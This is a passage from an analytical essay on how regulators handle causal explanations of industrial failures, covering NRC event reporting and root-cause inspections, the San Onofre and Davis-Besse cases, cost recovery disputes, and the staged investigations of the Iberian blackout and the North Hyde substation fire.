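| Reactors under Part 53 | 60 days after discovery | The same, if known | If the NRC asks in writing |
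| Pipelines, on PHMSA's 2010 forms | 30 days | One apparent cause, with "unknown" as an option | A supplemental report if the cause is still under investigation |
| Power grid, under NERC | 24 hours or the end of the next business day | Mainly the type of event | Causes follow in a voluntary analysis |

Regimes with shorter deadlines require less explanation at first. NERC's first report arrives soon enough to warn other grid companies but can't include much about why the event happened. The NRC gets more explanation in its written report because it has already received the urgent facts by telephone.

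### A reported fuel failure, link by link

The NRC's 2024 supplement summarises an event at a pressurised-water reactor where measurements of radioactivity suggested that between 6 and 12 fuel rods had started leaking in the first months of operation. The fuel in each rod sits in a thin metal tube, called cladding, which keeps radioactive material out of the cooling water.

When workers inspected the fuel after the shutdown at the end of the operating cycle, they found holes, mostly the size of a pinhole, in about 300 rods across 136 of the 157 assemblies. During the previous refuelling shutdown, workers had repaired the supports of the thermal shield, a structure inside the reactor vessel, and the machining had left metal debris behind. The debris had lodged near the bottom of the fuel and rubbed through the cladding.

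The required parts of a report let a reader check different pieces of this story. The method of discovery matters because the plant used two, and the early estimate, from coolant measurements, was too low by a factor of 25 to 50. A reader at another plant learns that a modest estimate from such measurements doesn't rule out widespread damage.

The times let the reader check whether the supposed cause came before the effect. It did, since the repair preceded the operating cycle in which the rods leaked. But the NRC's summary attributes the holes to "long-term fretting", meaning gradual wear from rubbing, even though some rods seem to have failed within months. Both can be true if debris wore through the first rods quickly and others more slowly. A reader would want dates for more of the failures before accepting that explanation.

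The failure mechanism implies where the holes should be. If debris got caught between the bottom fitting of an assembly and the first grid that holds the rods apart, the holes should be concentrated there. Holes scattered along the full length of the rods would point to another cause, such as a manufacturing defect.

The safety assessment needs figures as well as a conclusion. The concentration of radioactive iodine-131 in the cooling water averaged 0.025 microcuries per millilitre at the end of the cycle, then rose to 11.45 after the shutdown, about 458 times as much. A reader can compare both numbers with the plant's limits without relying on the utility's opinion of how serious the leak was.

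The corrective actions show how far back the utility traced the cause. Replacing 300 rods would deal with the damage but leave the debris in the reactor. Cleaning out the debris would protect the next load of fuel. Changing how workers contain and collect metal shavings would protect the plant the next time someone machines a part inside the vessel. The summary mentions none of these actions. It gives the direct cause and some of the history behind it, but doesn't explain why workers left the debris there, so a reader looking for a root cause would need the full report.

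### What a narrative adds to a cause code

The NRC's form also requires a single letter for the cause of each component failure. Under the 2013 guidance, A means personnel error, B means a fault in design, manufacture, construction or installation, and C means an external cause such as lightning. D means a defective procedure, and E means a failure of management or quality assurance. X covers everything else, including failures whose immediate cause nobody can identify. If several letters apply, the utility picks the one closest to the root cause.

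An analyst with thousands of reports can count codes to see whether defective procedures are becoming more common, which is much faster than reading every narrative. The codes can also help the analyst find the reports worth reading in full.

The debris case shows how much a letter code leaves out. The letter is A if workers ignored the rules on cleaning up, and D if the written procedure didn't tell them to clean up. One could also argue for B on the grounds that the debris came from installation work, or for E on the grounds that nobody supervised the repair. All four could be partly right, and each suggests a different correction. The code doesn't record which facts the utility relied on, so an analyst can't tell a firm judgement from a marginal one.

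The pump is easier to code because, under the guidance, an error made by following an incorrect procedure does not count as personnel error. The technician used the oil that the procedure specified, so the code is D. But D would also cover a procedure that omitted a step, or one that nobody could understand. Only the narrative shows that an engineer copied the line from another pump's procedure, which is why the plant should look for other copied lines.

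A narrative also lets the reader disagree with its author about a particular step. The reader can accept the first three steps and question the fourth, but can only accept or reject a code as a whole.

### How a good story can mislead

Unlike a code, a narrative can convince people because its parts fit together, even when they aren't true. Suppose an engineer is 90% confident of each of four links in the fuel story, given the links before it: that the repair left debris, that the coolant carried it to the fuel, that it lodged below the first grid, and that its rubbing made the holes. The chance that all four are right is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Adding a fifth uncertain link would make the story more complete but less likely to be entirely correct.

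Hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable a known outcome was, makes this worse. Once the bearing has seized, the wrong oil looks like an obvious danger, and the writer can easily say that the technician "failed to notice" it. The NRC's instruction to describe what the operators saw and understood partly corrects for this, because it makes the writer reconstruct what people knew before the failure. But it relies on honest and accurate memories, and the people involved know the outcome too.

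The writer also chooses which facts to include. In the fuel case, 136 assemblies contained failed rods and 21 did not. If inspectors found no debris in those 21, the debris explanation becomes much stronger. If they found just as much debris there, something else must have helped to make the holes. A report that described only the damaged assemblies could be accurate and still leave out the best test of its explanation.

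The reporting requirements do little to prevent this. The guidance calls for the basis of several claims: the estimated date of an event, the last time a component worked, the belief that a degraded component would still have done its job, and the conclusion that an event was insignificant. It does not call for the basis of the stated cause. Neither the rule nor the guidance calls for evidence for each causal link or a list of the explanations the utility ruled out. After fuel melted in NIST's reactor, NRC inspectors criticised NIST for not discussing alternative causes, but a power-reactor operator could leave alternative causes out of an event report and still cover every item on the list.

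Another example in the NRC's 2024 supplement shows how an early explanation can be wrong. A plant tested its fuel by "sipping", which means sampling for radioactive material that has leaked from an assembly. The results appeared to show that a large part of one type of fuel had failed, with four confirmed leaks and 12 suspected ones. The plant had tested the 12 suspects only once, so it asked the manufacturer for help and did further tests, which showed that none of them was leaking. Radioactive material trapped in deposits on the fuel had produced the abnormal readings. An account written after the first tests could have been clear, specific and in the right order, and still have blamed a bad batch of fuel for 12 leaks that did not exist.

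## When a regulator accepts the account

After a single failure, a utility may need regulators to accept its explanation three times: to get the case closed, to restart the plant, and to pass some of the cost on to customers.

An explanation can be good enough for one decision but not for another, because the consequences of a mistake differ. If the NRC wrongly accepts that bad oil stopped a pump, the pump may fail again. If a state commission wrongly accepts that the utility couldn't have prevented the failure, customers pay a bill that shareholders should have paid, even if the pump never fails again.

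### Closing a finding

The event report has to give a cause only "if known", but a separate rule can require the utility to find one. Criterion XVI, part of the NRC's quality-assurance rules in Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50, requires the utility to promptly identify and correct failures, defective materials and other "conditions adverse to quality". If a condition is significant, the utility must also determine its cause, act to prevent a repetition, and report both to its own managers. A utility that classes a failure as minor therefore has to fix it but doesn't have to find its cause.

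NRC inspectors check some of these explanations. They grade each problem by its importance to safety: Green for very low, White for low to moderate, Yellow for substantial and Red for high. The grades help determine each reactor's column in a table called the Action Matrix, which sets how much extra inspection the reactor gets. Most reactors are in Column 1 and get none. *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance* (Davies, 2026) reports that five reactors were in Column 2 for their 2025 performance.

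A reactor in Column 2 gets a supplemental inspection, which tests the utility's root-cause evaluation. Under the NRC's 2026 procedure, inspectors don't have to investigate the failure themselves, but they must challenge selected parts of the evaluation rather than just confirm that the utility has investigated. The NRC expects this to take 16 to 40 hours for one White problem and 80 to 120 hours for two. Acceptance at this level therefore means that the utility's reasoning held up in the parts inspectors challenged during that time.

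The questions go well beyond what an event report has to cover. In the pump example, inspectors would ask how long the wrong oil had been in the pump and why the test after maintenance didn't reveal it. They would also look for the other causes the utility had considered and its reasons for ruling them out, neither of which is requested in the reporting guidance.

Inspectors also ask how far the problem extends, in two senses. The extent of condition, as the NRC (2022) defines it, is how far the same fault exists elsewhere, so the utility should check the oil in its other pumps. The extent of cause is the potential for the same root cause to exist elsewhere. If the root cause was that nobody checked a line copied from another procedure, the utility should look for copied lines in procedures unrelated to oil.

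For each root cause, the utility needs at least one action to prevent a repetition, or a good explanation for having none. It also needs a way to measure whether its actions worked. The procedure warns inspectors that utilities sometimes overuse new training and paperwork, and suggests considering design changes instead. After fuel melted in its research reactor, NIST proposed mostly administrative corrections, which are the kind of plan this warning describes, although the procedure covers only power reactors.

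The NRC can accept a plan before the utility has carried it out. This used to be a weakness, because a utility could pass the inspection and then fall behind on the plan. After a 2019 audit by its inspector general, the agency changed the procedure so that inspectors record a date for each unfinished action and return to check it. If the utility fails any of the inspection's objectives, the NRC normally keeps the inspection open or conducts another.

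For reactors in Column 3, the NRC does more of the work itself. The NRC's *Supplemental Inspection Response to Action Matrix Column 3 (Degraded Performance) Inputs* (2021) has inspectors independently assess the extent of condition, the extent of cause, and whether the utility gave proper weight to safety culture as a cause. The utility still does the root-cause analysis, and the inspectors' job is to make sure it understands the causes.

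### Fewer inspections from 2026

The NRC has recently narrowed the circumstances that lead to these inspections. Its staff proposed the changes in *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025), and the commissioners approved them in January in *Staff Requirements* (2026).

| Findings in one area of a plant's performance | Earlier response | Response approved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
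| One White finding that the utility did not identify itself | Column 2 and a supplemental inspection | The same |
| One White finding that the utility identified itself | Column 2 and a supplemental inspection | No effect on the column, with a check during routine inspection |
| Three White findings that the utility did not identify itself | Column 3 and partly independent assessment | Column 2 |
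| One Yellow finding | Column 3 and partly independent assessment | The same |

The staff mainly argued that an extra inspection is a poor incentive, because a utility that discovers the bad oil before anyone needs the pump has done what the NRC wants. About 20% of White findings between 2015 and 2024 might have qualified for the new treatment. That figure is an estimate, because past inspection reports didn't always make clear whether the utility deserved the credit.

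The staff also noted that no plant had reached Column 3 by accumulating White findings since 2015, so the change was unlikely to hide a decline in performance. But a rule that no plant has triggered in ten years also puts little burden on utilities, and it is valuable because it helps catch an unusual plant whose failures are each fairly modest but share a cause. Inspectors will still look for shared causes when a plant has two White problems in the same area of safety, but without the independent assessment that Column 3 brings. One commissioner approved the credit for self-identified findings but thought the NRC should understand the combined effects of certain other elements before deciding on them.

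Routine inspections are shrinking too. The NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) proposed changes that, with those already approved, would cut direct inspection hours by 38%. According to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), the commissioners approved them. As evidence of better performance, the staff cited a fall of about 60% over 25 years in events that could have led to a serious accident, and an average number of findings above Green that had been about 70% lower since 2015 than before.

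The cut may have little effect on how many root-cause evaluations the NRC tests. Of the 84 findings above Green from 2015 to 2024, 65% were found because something failed, or through inspectors' responses to events, their follow-up of event reports, or samples by the inspectors stationed at each plant. The rest came from inspections of security, emergency planning and radiation safety. But the cut will make the number of findings harder to interpret, because a further fall could mean that the plants are safer or that inspectors are looking less.

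The duty to find causes may also change for some new plants. In July 2026 the NRC proposed an optional alternative to Appendix B for plants that repeat a design someone has already built and operated. The NRC (2026) described the alternative as more flexible and internationally aligned. Under the proposed text, an operator's programme must "identify the causes of problems" and plan to prevent recurrence. The operator can match its effort to the importance of the equipment, and the text doesn't single out significant conditions as Criterion XVI does. In *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards judged the alternative adequate and suggested also allowing it for the first plant of a new design.

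### San Onofre and permission to restart

The NRC would not let the San Onofre nuclear plant, on the California coast, restart without an explanation, and the plant never restarted. Each of its two working reactors had two steam generators, in which hot water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin tubes and boils separate water around them. The tube walls keep the radioactive water away from the steam that drives the turbine.

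On 31 January 2012, operators rapidly shut down Unit 3 because a steam generator tube appeared to be leaking. The steam generators were only a year old. According to the NRC's *Confirmatory Action Letter* (2012), Southern California Edison, the utility that ran the plant, tested every tube and found that tubes had been rubbing against each other and against the bars that held them in place. It then pressure-tested the 129 most worn tubes, and eight failed. Those eight might not have survived a larger accident, such as a break in the main steam pipe.

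Unit 2 was already shut down for refuelling. Its steam generators were a year older and had the same design, but the first tests showed wear only at the bars. Edison blocked 192 of their tubes, 186 of them as a precaution. Later tests found slight tube-to-tube wear in two Unit 2 tubes as well, so the units differed in how much of this wear they had.

The NRC relied on promises from the utility to keep the plant shut down. On 23 March, Edison wrote to the agency listing what it would do before restarting, and four days later the NRC confirmed the list in its own letter. Edison promised to find out why the tubes in Unit 3 had rubbed together and to prevent the same damage in both units. It could not begin starting up Unit 2 or heat up Unit 3 until the NRC had finished its review. The NRC could still issue a formal order if Edison didn't follow through.

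It is not entirely clear what the NRC had to accept before the San Onofre reactors could restart. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *San Onofre Unit 2 Steam Generator Root Cause Report* (2012), a letter from a group that often criticises the nuclear industry, describes the reactors as shut until the NRC had "reviewed and agreed with the root cause determination". Elmo Collins, who headed the NRC's regional office, said something similar to the press: the plant would stay shut until the NRC was satisfied that Edison understood the cause and had dealt with it. But the test in his letter was whether the reactors could run "without undue risk to public health and safety". Under that test, a regulator could be unsure which of two causes had worn the tubes and still conclude that a reactor was safe to run under either.

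The NRC used its own special inspection team partly to make sure that it understood the cause itself, rather than relying only on Edison. The NRC (2012) announced that it was sending the team the day after the first three tubes failed their pressure tests. The team reviewed how the manufacturer, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, had designed, built and shipped the Unit 3 steam generators, and how Edison had operated and tested them.

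The investigators traced the rubbing to fluid-elastic instability. When steam flows past a tube fast enough, a small movement of the tube changes the flow around it, and the changed flow pushes the tube further, so the vibration grows. Mitsubishi's computer model had predicted much slower steam than what flowed past the tubes, and the supports did little to stop the tubes vibrating in the plane of their U-shaped bends. Because of manufacturing differences, the supports held the tubes less firmly in Unit 3, which helps explain why two units with the same design wore so differently.

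In October 2012 Edison proposed to restart only Unit 2, at no more than 70% power, and to stop after 150 days to inspect the tubes. Lower power means slower steam, so if the explanation was right, the vibration shouldn't start. The proposal depended on the explanation more than a new design would have, because it kept the faulty design and only avoided the conditions that made it dangerous. The inspection would have tested the explanation as well as being a precaution.

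The NRC never ruled on it. According to the NRC's *SONGS Steam Generator Tube Degradation*, the staff still had to finish inspecting the corrective actions and reviewing both the technical case for the tubes and a licence change that Edison had requested in April 2013. In May a licensing board ruled that the restart plan needed a public hearing, which threatened further delay. In June Edison announced that it was retiring both reactors.

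Some critics think the response was out of proportion. *Confident response might have saved San Onofre*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, argues that no decision-maker compared the tiny safety consequences of a tube leak with the harm from the power sources that replaced the plant. Waiting for an explanation does cause harm, and a regulator that counts only the risks of restarting will miss it. But the size of the leak is a poor measure of the danger, because the tubes failed pressure tests of how they would hold up in a much worse accident.

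### Davis-Besse and the organisational cause

The NRC needed two explanations before it allowed the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio to restart. In March 2002, workers found a cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water, which contains boric acid, had leaked through a crack in a nozzle that passes through the lid, and the acid had eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining, not designed to hold the reactor's pressure, still kept the water in.

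The utility, FirstEnergy, finished a mainly technical root-cause report in April. It explained how the nozzle had cracked and how the leak had corroded the steel, and estimated that the corrosion had gone on for years. It did not explain why the staff had failed to find the hole, even though they had seen deposits of boric acid on the lid during earlier refuellings and had left some of them there.

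The NRC's restart checklist treated the cracking and corrosion separately from the organisation and its people. In August, FirstEnergy completed a second analysis and concluded that managers had put production ahead of safety and had done the minimum to satisfy regulations. A new lid would have dealt with the cracking and corrosion within months, but the management problems took much longer to correct, and the NRC did not allow the plant to restart until March 2004.

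FirstEnergy's consultants, the engineering firm Exponent, then gave a different account in a report completed in December 2006 to support the company's insurance claim for its losses. Exponent concluded that most of the cavity had formed in the last months before the shutdown. A cavity that forms in a few months is much easier to present as an accident than one that grows for years while staff overlook the signs.

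The new timing also mattered for safety, because if a leak could do that much damage within months, a plant that inspected its lid only at each refuelling might miss the next one. In May 2007 the NRC sent FirstEnergy a demand for information, a formal request that can lead to an order. It asked about the differences between the accounts and why the company had not brought the report to the agency sooner. In August the company agreed to a confirmatory order that required it to train staff on what the NRC needs to know and to set up a way of looking for safety information in reports written for commercial disputes.

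Both accounts could have been honest. The consultants had more than four years to study the damage, and engineers often revise an explanation as evidence accumulates. But the NRC had relied on the first account when it let the plant restart, so it had an interest in learning that the company was using a different one elsewhere.

### Who pays for the failure

Unlike restart decisions, relief claims depend on whether the operator should have prevented the failure. Under an incentive scheme run by Ofgem, Great Britain's energy regulator, local electricity networks gain or lose money depending on how many customers lose power and for how long. A company can ask Ofgem to exclude an exceptional event from its results.

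For severe weather, the test is largely statistical. The number of faults in a day has to be far above normal for the network. For other large events, such as damage by a third party, the company has to show that the cause was outside its control and that it did what it reasonably could to limit the interruption. Ofgem can have an independent engineer examine the claim.

This gives a company making a relief claim a reason to end its explanation at a cause outside its control. If a storm blows a tree onto a power line, for example, the company would prefer to stop at the storm, even if it had neglected to trim the tree. Under the NRC's rules for root causes, the investigator would have to go on to examine the trimming, because an act of nature can't be a root cause.

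US utility commissions usually apply a prudence test, judging whether the utility acted reasonably given what it knew, or should have known, at the time. The disputed cost is often replacement power, the electricity a utility buys while its own plant is shut. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt reactor is down for 10 days, so the utility must replace 240,000 megawatt-hours. If each megawatt-hour costs $50 to buy and saves $10 in fuel, the extra cost is $9.6 million. If imprudent maintenance caused only two of the 10 days, the commission might make shareholders pay $1.92 million and let customers pay the rest.

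Finding a root cause inside the company doesn't settle whether the company was imprudent. An engineer may have chosen the wrong oil after checking everything a careful engineer would have checked. Utilities know that commissions and courts may read their root-cause reports. Southern California Edison's *Root Cause Evaluation* (2012) opens with a statement that it is an "after-the-fact hindsight-based analysis" and that much of its information was unavailable to the people involved at the time. The statement is a fair warning about hindsight bias and also close to what the utility's lawyer would argue in a prudence case.

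One of the largest of these decisions concerned San Onofre. In 2012 the California Public Utilities Commission opened an investigation that would have examined whether Edison was to blame for the problems with the plant's steam generators. Edison had bought them from Mitsubishi, but the NRC later cited Edison for not checking the design adequately. The commission never decided whether Edison was to blame. In November 2014 it approved a settlement that divided about $4.7 billion in costs, including replacement power and the money still tied up in the plant. Customers would pay about $3.3 billion, or 70%.

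The settlement came under attack after it emerged that an Edison executive had privately discussed its terms with the commission's president in 2013. The commission fined Edison $16.7 million for failing to disclose private contacts, and in 2018 it approved a revised settlement that saved customers another $775 million. The commission had allocated billions of dollars in costs without determining why the steam generators failed. A settlement can be reasonable when proving the cause would take years, but it leaves no official finding about whether the utility was careless.

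### Whether acceptance rewards convenient causes

One objection to tying restart or money to an explanation is that operators will look for causes that suit them. An operator that wants to restart will prefer a cause it can correct quickly, such as a cracked nozzle, to one that takes two years to correct, such as its managers' priorities. An operator that wants financial relief will prefer a cause outside its control. These aims can conflict, because a utility that blames its own training can promise the NRC better training but weakens its case that it acted prudently.

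These cases show that companies can face financial pressure when they choose a cause, though they don't prove that anyone chose one for that reason. FirstEnergy's first account of Davis-Besse dealt mainly with the cause the company could fix by replacing a part. The later account, which made the damage look more sudden, came from consultants the company had hired for an insurance claim.

NRC inspectors can test a utility's account by asking why it ruled out the less convenient causes, and this sometimes leads to a correction. NIST corrected its claim about how much its reactor's power had swung before the accident when inspectors challenged it. But an inspector with 40 hours works mostly from evidence the utility has collected, and a utility that never examined its managers' decisions will have little on file about them.

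Independent review helps more when the reviewers collect their own evidence, as the NRC's team did at San Onofre. Such reviews also cost more, so regulators save them for serious cases. Who hires the reviewer also matters. Exponent was a separate company from FirstEnergy, but FirstEnergy had hired it to support one side of a dispute.

Penalties can deter lying. Information that a US reactor operator gives the NRC must be complete and accurate in all important respects, and knowingly misleading a federal agency is a crime. In 2001, while FirstEnergy was trying to postpone shutting down its Davis-Besse reactor for inspections, employees misled the NRC about how thorough past inspections of the reactor's lid had been. The NRC fined the company $5.45 million in 2005. In 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution, and juries later convicted two former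 employees.

Fines have to be large to deter false accounts on their own. Suppose a false account would save a utility $100 million, with a 20% chance that the utility is caught and loses the saving. Its expected gain before any fine is $80 million. Because it would pay the fine only one time in five, the fine would have to exceed $400 million for lying to lose money on average. The threat of prison may deter individual employees more than such a fine deters the company.

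None of these penalties applies to an account that is selective but true. The storm did blow down the tree, and the nozzle did crack. When an incident has several causes, an operator can emphasise the convenient one without making a false statement. Inspectors can object that the analysis is incomplete, but a prosecutor would have no grounds for charges.

A regulator can also reduce the amount of money that depends on the explanation. Suppose a commission makes customers pay all of a $10 million bill if it finds the utility blameless, and none of it otherwise. The choice of cause is then worth up to $10 million to the utility. If customers always pay between 30% and 70%, whatever the cause, that choice is worth at most $4 million. Ofgem's fault count for severe weather works in a similar way, because a company can't change the number of faults by describing the storm differently. But such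 rules are less fair in individual cases, because a careful company may pay for a failure it couldn't have prevented, and a careless one may get relief because the weather was bad enough.

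## Why conclusions about lessons are deferred

Deferral means holding back conclusions about causes or lessons until an investigation has reached a stated stage, such as the end of laboratory tests. A regulator that wants a well-tested account usually has to wait for one, and other plants may be running with the same fault in the meantime. The regulator can still act on that risk while the investigation continues. People often confuse urgent safety action, findings of cause and general lessons, but only the findings and lessons can wait.

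An urgent safety action reduces a danger that may exist now. When the badly lubricated pump stops, staff can check the backup's oil the same afternoon, because a reasonable suspicion is enough to justify looking. A finding of cause explains why this pump stopped, so the investigator needs evidence against other explanations, such as a worn bearing. A general lesson is advice for other people, such as having a second engineer check any line copied from another procedure. It also requires evidence about other plants, because the advice would be useless at a plant where nobody copies lines, even if the finding about the pump is correct.

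US investigators recommended a safety change before they had determined why a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan airport on 29 January 2025, killing 67 people. Forty-one days after the collision, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, urged the aviation regulator to ban helicopters from part of a route whenever planes were using certain runways. The board had found that planes and helicopters near the airport came within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically 85 times between October 2021 and December 2024. These encounters were enough to show that the route was dangerous, whatever had caused the collision.

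### Accident reports in stages

Aviation has the most established system for deferring conclusions. Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, the international standard for investigating air accidents, separates early facts from later conclusions. The NTSB does much the same.

| Document | Timing | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Annex 13 preliminary report | Within 30 days | Early facts |
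| Annex 13 interim statement | Each anniversary, if there is no final report yet | Progress and any safety issues |
| Annex 13 final report | Within 12 months if possible | Causes and recommendations |
| NTSB preliminary report | Usually about 30 days | Early facts, without a cause |
| NTSB public docket | No fixed date, but usually before the final report | Evidence such as interviews and laboratory results |
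| NTSB final report | Usually 12 to 24 months | Probable cause and recommendations |

Investigators often miss the twelve-month target. In December 2025 the Japan Transport Safety Board (2025) published its second interim report on a collision between two aircraft at Tokyo's Haneda airport in January 2024. The board described the past year's progress and warned that it might revise the contents if new information emerged.

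Staging also lets the NTSB use companies' expertise without letting the companies write the conclusions. Airlines and manufacturers help the board collect facts because their engineers know the equipment best. They can propose findings, but they can't take part in the board's analysis. Once the docket is open, outsiders can check much of the evidence.

### The Iberian blackout

Continental Spain and Portugal lost all power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. Two days later, Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2025) noted that many media outlets had already blamed renewable energy or climate policy, although very little data was available.

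EU rules required an expert panel to investigate. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, set one up on 12 May. Its leaders came from the Austrian and Hungarian grid companies, which the blackout had not affected, but its members included an expert from Red Eléctrica, Spain's grid operator. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, the panel worked in two phases, first reconstructing the events and then looking for root causes.

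The panel published its factual report on 3 October, 158 days after the blackout and before the legal deadline of 28 October. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the panel identified a voltage surge as the immediate cause but did not examine what had triggered it. The panel's slides for a workshop later that month (ESIG, *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*, 2025) listed "analysis", "root causes" and "recommendations" as things the report did not contain.

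The final report followed on 20 March 2026, 326 days after the blackout. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the panel's press briefing, presents a tree of interacting causes and no single root cause. Much of the tree concerns reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and connected equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. When the voltage rose too high, protection systems disconnected generators, which then stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected. Spain lost more than 2.5 gigawatts of generation in about 78 seconds, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

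Between October and March the panel worked out which of the facts it had already published were causes. In October it reported that conventional power stations had absorbed less reactive power than the reference values required. By March it had concluded that their ineffective voltage control was one of the causes. It had also reported that the first transformer disconnected when the voltage on its transmission side was 417.9 kilovolts, although the Spanish grid was allowed to run at up to 435. In the final report the panel found that many protection settings either broke the applicable requirements or did not suit the system's needs.

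The panel also ran simulations to test explanations. The simulations indicated that a larger reserve of equipment able to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. More inertia, the resistance to sudden changes that heavy spinning generators provide, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe.

People who blamed renewables in April were partly right about the facts but could easily have drawn the wrong lesson. Many wind and solar plants did make the voltage problem worse. They ran in a mode that tied their absorption of reactive power to their output, so when output fell they absorbed less, regardless of voltage. But Spanish rules had them run that way, and the panel recommended letting them respond to voltage instead. Someone who concluded in April that Spain simply needed more spinning generators might have spent heavily on inertia without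 preventing another such cascade.

Even in its final report, the panel could not establish why certain generators had disconnected, because their owners said they had no fault recordings. Some events also happened so close together that badly synchronised clocks made their order hard to determine. WattClarity quotes the panel on both problems in *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) and asks how complete the tree of causes can be. The central explanation probably still holds, since it rests on voltage measurements and simulations as well as individual plants' records. How much particular plants were to blame is less certain.

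The panel left liability to national authorities, but PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* notes that Red Eléctrica denied any wrongdoing after the panel reported.

### The North Hyde fire

The investigation of a fire in London took less than a third as long. Late on 20 March 2025, a transformer caught fire at the North Hyde substation, and within half an hour the site had lost all its electricity supplies. Heathrow Airport closed for most of the next day. The energy secretary and Ofgem asked the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which directs Britain's electricity grid, to investigate. They wanted an initial report within six weeks and a final one by the end of June.

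NESO's *North Hyde Review Interim Report* (2025), dated 6 May, gave a timeline and stated that the root cause "remains unknown". It listed the maintenance history as a line of enquiry but drew no conclusion from it. Police had already said on 25 March that they had found no evidence that the fire was suspicious. NESO warned that the forensic work might not finish by June and said it was considering how to publish in that case.

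The forensic results arrived in time for NESO's *North Hyde Review Final Report* (2025), which NESO submitted on 30 June, 102 days after the fire. According to the report, moisture had most likely entered one of the transformer's bushings, the insulated connections that carry high-voltage electricity. The moisture caused a short circuit, and electrical arcs then ignited the transformer's oil.

National Grid, which owned the transformer, had hired the engineering firm Doble to examine it. Doble took the bushings apart and found moisture and arc damage in the one that had failed, but no arc damage in the other two high-voltage bushings. The London Fire Brigade reached a similar conclusion in its own investigation. NESO thought greater certainty was unlikely because fire had damaged the transformer so badly. Waiting another year would therefore probably not have helped.

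NESO identified the organisational failure from a database record of an oil sample taken from the same bushing in July 2018. The sample showed moisture in the worst category, which under National Grid's guidance meant "an imminent fault". The guidance required the company to keep the transformer out of service until it had replaced the bushing or taken other precautions, but nobody took these precautions.

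National Grid then missed several chances to notice the problem. It postponed the transformer's basic maintenance in 2021 for more urgent work, in 2022 because of a problem with a neighbouring transformer, and in 2024 because of a defect at another substation. Basic maintenance did not include sampling the bushing oil, but engineers could have taken a sample while the transformer was switched off. Meanwhile, the company scanned the equipment every three months. The scans could not detect moisture in the bushing, but they might have revealed damage from it. Scans in December 2024 raised no concerns, and the next were due three days after the fire.

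NESO also had to correct a basic figure between its two reports. In May it counted 66,919 customers without power. By June it had learned of another 4,736 supplied through small independent networks, bringing the total to 71,655.

The forensic finding had to wait until the firefighters had finished and Doble had taken the bushings apart. But the 2018 reading had been in National Grid's system for almost seven years, so the company could have searched for other neglected readings as soon as it suspected the bushing, before anyone had proved what started the fire. It did begin a review of all its recorded oil samples after the fire, though NESO does not say when.

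NESO made 12 recommendations, several of them addressed to the whole energy industry. One was that companies should regularly review problems they have recorded but not resolved. The extent of such neglect is less clear. Ofgem's *National Grid Electricity Transmission* describes a later independent audit of equipment at 20 of the company's substations, which found generally good management and led Ofgem to ask for a review of five broad areas. The 2018 reading was therefore not a sign that National Grid neglected its equipment everywhere, although an audit of 20 substations could easily miss one forgotten oil sample.

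### When the investigation may stop

Both grid investigations found a cause, but some failures are never explained. A relay, the device that detects an electrical fault and signals a circuit breaker to open, can malfunction once and then pass every test. NERC, the grid standards body, covers this in its standard PRC-004, which applies when a protection system fails to act, acts too slowly or disconnects something it should have left connected.

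The owner has 120 days after the breaker operates to decide whether its protection system worked properly. If the system did not work properly and the owner doesn't know why, the owner must investigate at least once every two full calendar quarters until it finds the cause or declares that it has not identified one.

An owner that finds the cause has 60 days to plan a correction and consider whether its other protection systems need it too. It can instead explain why a correction is beyond its control or would not make the grid more reliable.

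The declaration lets engineers end an investigation without naming a cause they don't believe in. Otherwise they would have to do that or keep testing a relay that works. But the owner decides when to give up, and the standard sets a minimum pace for investigating without requiring a minimum amount of effort. An owner might test the relay a few times, declare that it found no cause and leave a faulty design in service. A regulator could look for this by counting each owner's declarations, although a high count could also be due to bad luck.

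The US rule for gas pipelines, 49 CFR 192.617, requires operators to investigate failures, send the broken pipe to a laboratory where appropriate, and write the lessons into their procedures, training and manuals. If an operator learns that a weld failed because of bad technique, for example, it must update its welding instructions and training to reflect that.

The rule sets no general deadline for this. For certain ruptures and emergency valve closures, mainly on large gas pipelines, operators must complete a summary within 90 days. If the investigation is unfinished, they must review its status every quarter until they complete a final summary, which a senior executive must sign. The reviews can prolong an investigation that a company would rather drop, but they give someone a regular occasion to ask why it is taking so long.

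PRC-004 and the pipeline rule apply lessons mainly within the company that had the failure. PRC-004 requires an owner to consider its other equipment, and the pipeline rule requires an operator to change its manuals. Another company with the same relay or welding technique may not hear about the lesson unless a regulator or industry body passes it on.

### The case for waiting

The main argument for waiting is that once investigators have named a cause, they tend to look for evidence that fits it and explain away evidence that doesn't. Publishing the conclusion makes this worse, because changing it then requires a public correction. If NESO had announced in May that an ageing transformer had failed, its staff might have spent June studying the age of Britain's transformers. They would not have found the mistake from the company's own assessment of the transformer's condition, because it left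 out the bushings, which are replaceable.

Even a correct early account can cause this problem. Spain's government published its account of the blackout in June 2025, and Sanchez Molina, in *Shedding light on the Iberian blackout*, found that the panel's October report fundamentally agreed with it. The government may have got the events right, or the panel may have started from the same assumptions, and a reader can't tell which from the agreement alone. The panel's later simulations are better evidence.

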